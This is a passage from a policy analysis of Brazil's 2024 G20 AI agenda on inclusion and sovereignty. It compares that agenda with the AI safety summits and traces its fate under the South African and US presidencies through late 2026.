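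The New Delhi text focuses more on access than on inequality. It does not use the words "inequality", "digital divide" or "developing countries", and it does not mention market concentration. The word "safety" is also absent, and the relevant section refers instead to "secure and trusted" AI. By these measures, Brazil's themes were most prominent at the Paris summit, although the later New Delhi summit took place in the Global South.

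Lula's speech on 19 February was much sharper than the declaration. "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination", he said, according to the Brazilian presidency's *Mission to India* (Planalto, 2026). He said that a handful of conglomerates were taking data from citizens, companies and public bodies without giving their countries an equivalent return. He also called for global governance of AI under UN leadership, according to the news agency ANBA. His foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, also argued for global rules and warned against repeating "the mistakes of the past", according to Indian Abroad (2026).

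The declaration does not mention the UN. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, described this as a defeat for Brazil on the point it cared about most. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, wrote in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that Lula had been reluctant to sign because of this omission and that Brazil endorsed the text at the last minute. Görgen gave no source, and Dias took the story from him, so it rests on one account.

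India and Brazil had different aims. Rafael Zanatta, the director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that India was pursuing an industrial policy of chips, minerals and data centres that suited the United States. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on supply chains for AI and semiconductors, of which Brazil is not a member. But Brazil's position was more mixed than Lula's speech suggested. After speaking, he met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed attracting data centres to Brazil, and left with a promise to deepen the partnership.

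The US delegation endorsed the declaration, although its leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. If so, the omission of the UN, which disappointed Brazil, may also have made it easier for the US to endorse the declaration.

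### Did the G20 change the summits?

There is little evidence that Brazil's G20 agenda influenced the summits. In Paris, governments listed the G20 among many existing initiatives without mentioning Brazil's presidency, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention the G20. The Seoul ministers' statement, which Brazil did not sign, already had a chapter on inclusion four months before Maceió. The G20 had not agreed on any text about market concentration, so the Paris passage on that subject cannot have come from one.

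Brookings has a simpler explanation for the shift in focus from safety to the spread of AI: much of the world wants the technology and fears that cost, regulation or unsuitable systems will prevent its adoption. India, which co-chaired one summit and hosted the next, had its own reasons to push for the shift. Brazilian diplomats may well have helped through their speeches and contacts, but they are not credited in any summit text.

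The clearest case of borrowing predates Brazil's presidency. The Bletchley declaration lists issues, from human rights and explainability to human oversight and data protection, in the same order and almost the same words as the list from the G20's New Delhi summit of September 2023. The declaration probably took the list from there, which suggests that other forums can adopt G20 wording within two months when it is uncontroversial.

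### The arguments for putting inclusion first

One argument is that existing harms deserve attention before possible future ones. Lula told the New Delhi summit that disinformation manipulated with AI distorts elections and puts democracy at risk. The unions and civil society groups behind the São Luís Declaration had similar reasons for drawing attention to the pay and working conditions of people who label training data. These problems can be seen without forecasts about future models. But the argument is weaker as a reason to leave out severe risks altogether, because governments regularly prepare for disasters that have not happened.

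Görgen wrote that countries without "billions of dollars in processing power, data, and talent" cannot negotiate as equals, however many meetings they are invited to. Testing frontier models does not change who owns them. He also argued that voluntary cooperation has always left technological dependence in place, because nothing obliges the owners of the technology to share it. He was criticising the New Delhi text, but his point applies equally to the voluntary technology transfer in the Maceió declaration.

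In a report with the Centre for European Policy Studies, Brookings researchers concluded that most countries cannot build every layer of AI themselves, from chips to applications. They recommended that governments identify where they depend on others, diversify their suppliers and concentrate on what they can do well. This approach is compatible with much of Brazil's programme, such as language models and training, but not with full independence.

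The third argument is about legitimacy. Lula and Görgen both wanted states to write the rules through multilateral bodies. Görgen cited ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, as a warning. In his view, its model of shared decisions among companies, governments and civil society ended in control by large American firms. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* is more favourable to that model, but finds that inclusion at the summits has not yet led to meaningful influence over decisions.

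Supporters of the Bletchley approach can reply that a small group can test models without waiting for 193 states to agree. Governments at Bletchley gave developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and those companies are based in few countries. These are good reasons to keep the testing group small, but not to let it decide for everyone which risks are acceptable.

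### The arguments against, and how far the two fit together

The leaders in Seoul recognised that "all states will be affected" by AI's benefits and risks. An engineered disease or a large cyberattack would not stay within rich countries, and places with weak health systems and few security specialists would probably suffer most. This is a serious objection to the G20 texts by Brazil's own standard, because an agenda on behalf of poorer countries should cover the dangers they are least protected against.

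Wider access can also add to the danger. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, as the Seoul ministers feared, each unprotected copy makes that help available to more people. In Maceió, ministers promoted open-source technology without discussing this risk. A developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, after publishing them. This is a strong objection to open release only for the most capable models. For most systems it hardly matters, and open models are one of the few cheap ways for a poorer country to build its own services.

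Lula has not denied that AI is dangerous. In New Delhi he said that every major innovation has "a dual character" and raises ethical and political questions. Those who share his view can also argue that exclusion is a safety problem, since a government without computing power or trained staff has to rely on a foreign company's assurance that its system is safe.

Progress in AI has made both concerns more pressing in 2026. According to Brookings, experts at the New Delhi summit described how hard it was to test new abilities when models were already reaching the top of existing benchmarks. More capable systems can do more damage if safeguards fail, so the G20's silence on frontier AI looks worse than it did in 2024. These systems are also worth more to whoever controls them. Görgen noted that access to the latest chips can determine whether a country can develop language models at all, and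 that the United States had offered Pax Silica members help in buying them. The Bletchley declaration does not address who owns computing power, an equally large gap.

The leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and there are practical reasons to agree. Their ministers wanted tests that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. A safeguard that works in English may fail in a language with little training data, and its speakers are best placed to find out. The kind of capacity building Brazil wanted could train them. The technical work also continues whatever the summit declarations emphasise. Brookings notes that the network of safety institutes still meets, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, presented a new international safety report in New Delhi.

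The two agendas conflict over the most powerful models. Görgen regretted that the New Delhi text had nothing on compulsory licensing, which would force companies to let others use their models. A government that feared severe misuse would want to restrict some of those models until developers had shown they were safe. Neither the G20 nor the summits have agreed on who should decide in such a case. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that New Delhi created no means of enforcement, and leaves that task to the UN's new dialogue on AI.

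## What became of the agenda, 2025 to December 2026

No G20 body enforces members' commitments. The most systematic evidence of compliance comes from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which scores a sample of commitments after each summit. Its sample for the Rio summit included none from the AI section. The next two presidencies had more influence on the agenda than this monitoring did. South Africa took it further than Brazil had but could not get every member to agree, and the United States then dropped most of it.

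### What the Rio scores measure

*The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments* (Warren 2024), written for the research group, counts 174 commitments in the leaders' declaration. Eight concern digital technology, and five of those come from the AI section. The count leaves out the call for capacity building in developing countries, one of Brazil's few additions to the leaders' text on AI, probably because the group counts only promises of future action by the members themselves.

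The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assesses 13 of the 174 commitments. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. It then converts the average into a percentage, with −1 becoming 0% and 0 becoming 50%, so a member that has started work but finished nothing gets 50%.

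The scored promise closest to Brazil's AI agenda was to work with digital platforms and others on transparency and responsibility. Members averaged +0.57, or 79%. Thirteen, including China, got full marks, seven got 0, and Mexico got −1. Wu and Kaur explain that a government earned full marks by taking "strong action" in meetings with both platforms and other stakeholders. The test did not cover whether platforms then disclosed more about their systems.

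The item just before it on Warren's list is the promise to use digital technologies to reduce inequalities. That promise was central to Brazil's theme, but nobody scored it. The group did score the promise to reform global governance, another of Lula's priorities, and its average of +0.05 (52%) was the second-lowest of the 13.

Across all 13 promises, Brazil and the European Union scored highest, at +0.85, and the United States scored lowest, at −0.46. The US had scored +0.89 on the New Delhi promises a year earlier. The two samples contain different promises, but the fall is very large, and Donald Trump returned to office two months into the Rio period.

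The perfect score that Raina and Batra gave New Delhi's promise on AI is no more informative. Of the nine promises assessed that year, it was the only one on which every member got full marks, and members could earn them without starting anything new. Argentina's evidence included a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which every other G20 country could also have cited because it was adopted by consensus. Since the promise was only to work together, the score shows that governments kept talking about AI, but not whether its benefits reached more people.

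### The toolkit, the guidelines and the climate fund

The presidency's other products are harder to trace. Digital and AI ministers issued long statements on AI policy at their 2025 and 2026 meetings, but neither the Cape Town task force's statement nor the Chapel Hill ministers' statement mentions UNESCO's readiness toolkit or the labour ministers' guidelines for AI at work. This is only weak evidence that governments dropped them, since labour ministers negotiate separately and a country can use a toolkit without telling the G20. But it suggests that neither became a reference point for later presidencies.

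Brazil's work on information integrity had a more tangible result, the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which Brazil, the UN and UNESCO launched at the Rio summit. The initiative supports research, journalism and campaigns against climate disinformation. Chile, Denmark, France, Morocco, Sweden and the United Kingdom were the first countries to back it. UNESCO runs its fund, which had a target of 10 to 15 million dollars over three years, and Brazil provided the first million. In November 2025, a group of governments issued a declaration on the subject at the COP30 climate conference in Belém, Brazil.

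This is a small sum for a worldwide problem, and only some G20 members take part. But the initiative has a budget and an organisation in charge of it, and the ministers in Maceió had provided neither for anything in their AI chapter. Membership was voluntary, so Brazil did not need the agreement of governments that disliked the idea.

### South Africa goes further and loses consensus

South Africa chaired the G20 from December 2024 to November 2025 and set up the AI task force that leaders in Rio had said they looked forward to. Research ICT Africa, which advised the presidency throughout the year, describes in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* an agenda that covered the whole chain of AI production, from labour exploitation in mining to data labelling, content moderation, and the energy and water that data centres use. It credits Brazil and India with earlier gains. It also describes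 the G20's previous work on AI as narrowly about privacy and security, which does not fit the 2024 Maceió declaration well.

Members did not agree on a joint text. The digital ministers' meeting ended on 29 September 2025 with a chair's statement, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), and the task force's meeting ended a day later, also with a chair's statement. South Africa, as chair, is therefore responsible for the content of both.

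Research ICT Africa blames "key G20 Member States" for the failure but does not name them, and no public record shows who objected to which sentence. The United States is an obvious candidate, though the institute blamed more than one state. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive AI in February, and it later boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg.

The task force's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), has much in common with the Maceió declaration. It repeats the formula of "risk-based", "human-centric", "development-oriented" and "innovation-friendly" policy, and welcomes the same two UN resolutions. But South Africa also restored several points that had shrunk or disappeared during Brazil's negotiations:

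- The chair promised to promote access to computing power in African countries, along with training, datasets and infrastructure.
- Research cooperation should build "shared and locally grounded capabilities", with funding mechanisms to support it.
- Countries are entitled to regulate AI themselves, in line with international law.
- People who hold data in indigenous and local languages should get "fair remuneration" for it.
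- An annex encourages technology companies to contribute to AI development in the countries where they extract value from data.

The last two are close to what the São Luís groups had wanted in 2024. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, praised the task force in its statement to the Cape Town meeting for addressing priorities that developing members had championed. It also asked for the UN to keep a central role (South Centre, 2025).

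Brazil accepted weaker wording and got the signatures of the United States and China, while South Africa kept more of the substance in a text that no other member is bound to defend. Even an agreed G20 declaration is not legally binding, so South Africa may have given up less than it seems, but a later presidency can ignore a chair's statement more easily.

The main practical result was the AI for Africa Initiative, which the African Union developed with the South African presidency. It is a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. In the statement, the chair encouraged "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" and long-term partnerships to build AI capabilities under African control, but named no donor, sum or deadline. UNESCO also set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI policies that respect human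 rights. The facility is the nearest thing to a successor to Brazil's toolkit, which offered countries a questionnaire.

Leaders adopted their declaration in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025, with the United States absent. They welcomed the task force's work, reaffirmed the 2019 principles and recalled their commitments from New Delhi and Rio, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. The declaration also covers sovereign AI capabilities for Africa and the UNESCO facility. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) called this the start of a move from talk of inclusion to "frameworks of action and infrastructure". The wording does make that move, but whether any infrastructure follows depends on voluntary contributions.

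### The United States changes the subject

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. Its three themes were economic prosperity through lighter regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies, according to the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). The department described this as a return to the G20's "core mission" of growth. The United States also cut the number of working groups to four, including one on innovation.

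Before the G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official told Reuters that the US would urge members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video. Lula had complained in 2024 about the power of a handful of companies, and the heads of some of them were guest speakers at the 2026 meeting.

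The meeting ended on 2 September 2026 with a statement that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) called a consensus. But the statement is made in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", wording that does not establish that every member agreed. Brazil sent a delegation, and its head met China's vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

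The G20 innovation ministers (2026) set out the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies in their statement. Under the principles, governments should invest in basic research, speed up the path from laboratory to market, and make new technology easier to adopt. They should apply existing sector rules where they can, and write new ones only for problems those rules cannot address. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*).

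| Subject | Maceió, 2024 | Cape Town, 2025 | Chapel Hill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | agreed by all members | chair's statement | agreed by the ministers present |
| Who should gain | developing countries, as AI may widen digital divides | developing countries, especially in Africa | "all our peoples" |
| Computing power | developing countries should be better able to use it | promote access in African countries | a condition for AI in public services |
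| Technology transfer | encouraged, if voluntary | open software and data, on voluntary terms | compulsory transfer is a trade barrier |
| United Nations | two resolutions acknowledged | the same two welcomed | no mention |
| Information integrity | a full chapter | a paragraph, mainly on deepfakes | no mention |

The Chapel Hill ministers kept inclusion in part but gave it a different meaning. They wanted workers to have training and the benefits of innovation to be "widely shared", mostly within each member's own population. They did not write about inequality or digital divides, and they mentioned developing countries only once, in a sentence about help with running intellectual property systems. They also endorsed "robust" protection for trade secrets, whereas the São Luís groups had asked for weaker protection.

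The meaning of "sovereignty" also changed. In Brasília in 2024 it meant public control over infrastructure, data and foreign platforms. In Chapel Hill it meant that each country should make its own AI policy, but ministers also listed "unnecessary data localization mandates", which require companies to keep data inside a country, among the barriers to remove. Both a government that wants to keep its citizens' data at home and a company opposing it could cite the Chapel Hill text.

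Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) summarised the outcome as a call to refrain from rules that would hinder innovation. The ministers' statement is a little softer, accepting "risk-based approaches" for particular sectors and acknowledging the 2019 principles. As the US had wanted, ministers created no new institution, but they left room for "engagement in international discussions". Jiang had argued in Chapel Hill that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards and that open source was a way to close the digital divide, but the statement includes neither point.

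On public services, the Chapel Hill text is more practical than Brazil's. The 2024 survey of AI in government had collected descriptions of systems without evaluating them. The ministers in 2026 aimed to run pilots, develop measures for each use, and expand what works. They did not ask for checks that the systems treat poorer or marginalised people fairly, although the 2024 survey had identified the lack of such checks as the main gap.

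### Before the Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at the Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the US president's family. Local experts expect AI to be a major topic (Ceballos, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). From 10 to 12 December, the leaders' envoys will try to settle the remaining disagreements (The Miami Focal, *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit*, 2026).

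The guest list for the Miami summit leaves out several supporters of the earlier agenda. *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the US has dropped South Africa and added Poland. *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reports that the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN have not been invited either. In Rio, leaders had recognised a role for the UN in governing AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

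Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' articles for the summit, gives some idea of who now argues for fairness in AI. Xi's article is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", and Lula's "A return to sustained growth". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wrote about AI, climate and the G20 agenda for 2027, when the United Kingdom takes over the presidency.

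### Where Brazil took its case

Brazil had already moved much of its argument to other forums. In 2025 it chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia but no G7 country. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They put the UN at the centre and defended digital sovereignty and each country's right to regulate, in terms the G20 had not used under Brazil. The South Centre found that South Africa's task force "echoed" this statement. If so, Brazil's ideas returned to the G20 through BRICS, in a stronger form than Brazil had negotiated there in 2024.

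The drawback of BRICS was its narrower membership. It includes several large markets and one leading AI power, China, but the American companies that Lula had complained about answer to a government outside the group.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, with the dialogue's first two meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is close to the one the São Luís groups had proposed, and every UN member has a seat in the dialogue, as Lula had demanded. But the G20 deserves little credit, because UN members had already agreed on both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted nine days after the Maceió meeting, after months of negotiation. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion, so neither can make a company share its technology.

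Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill on 10 December 2024, three weeks after the Rio summit, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The senators set stricter duties for riskier systems and gave people a right to contest certain automated decisions. They also wanted developers to pay for copyrighted works used in training, a question the G20 leaders had left open in Rio.
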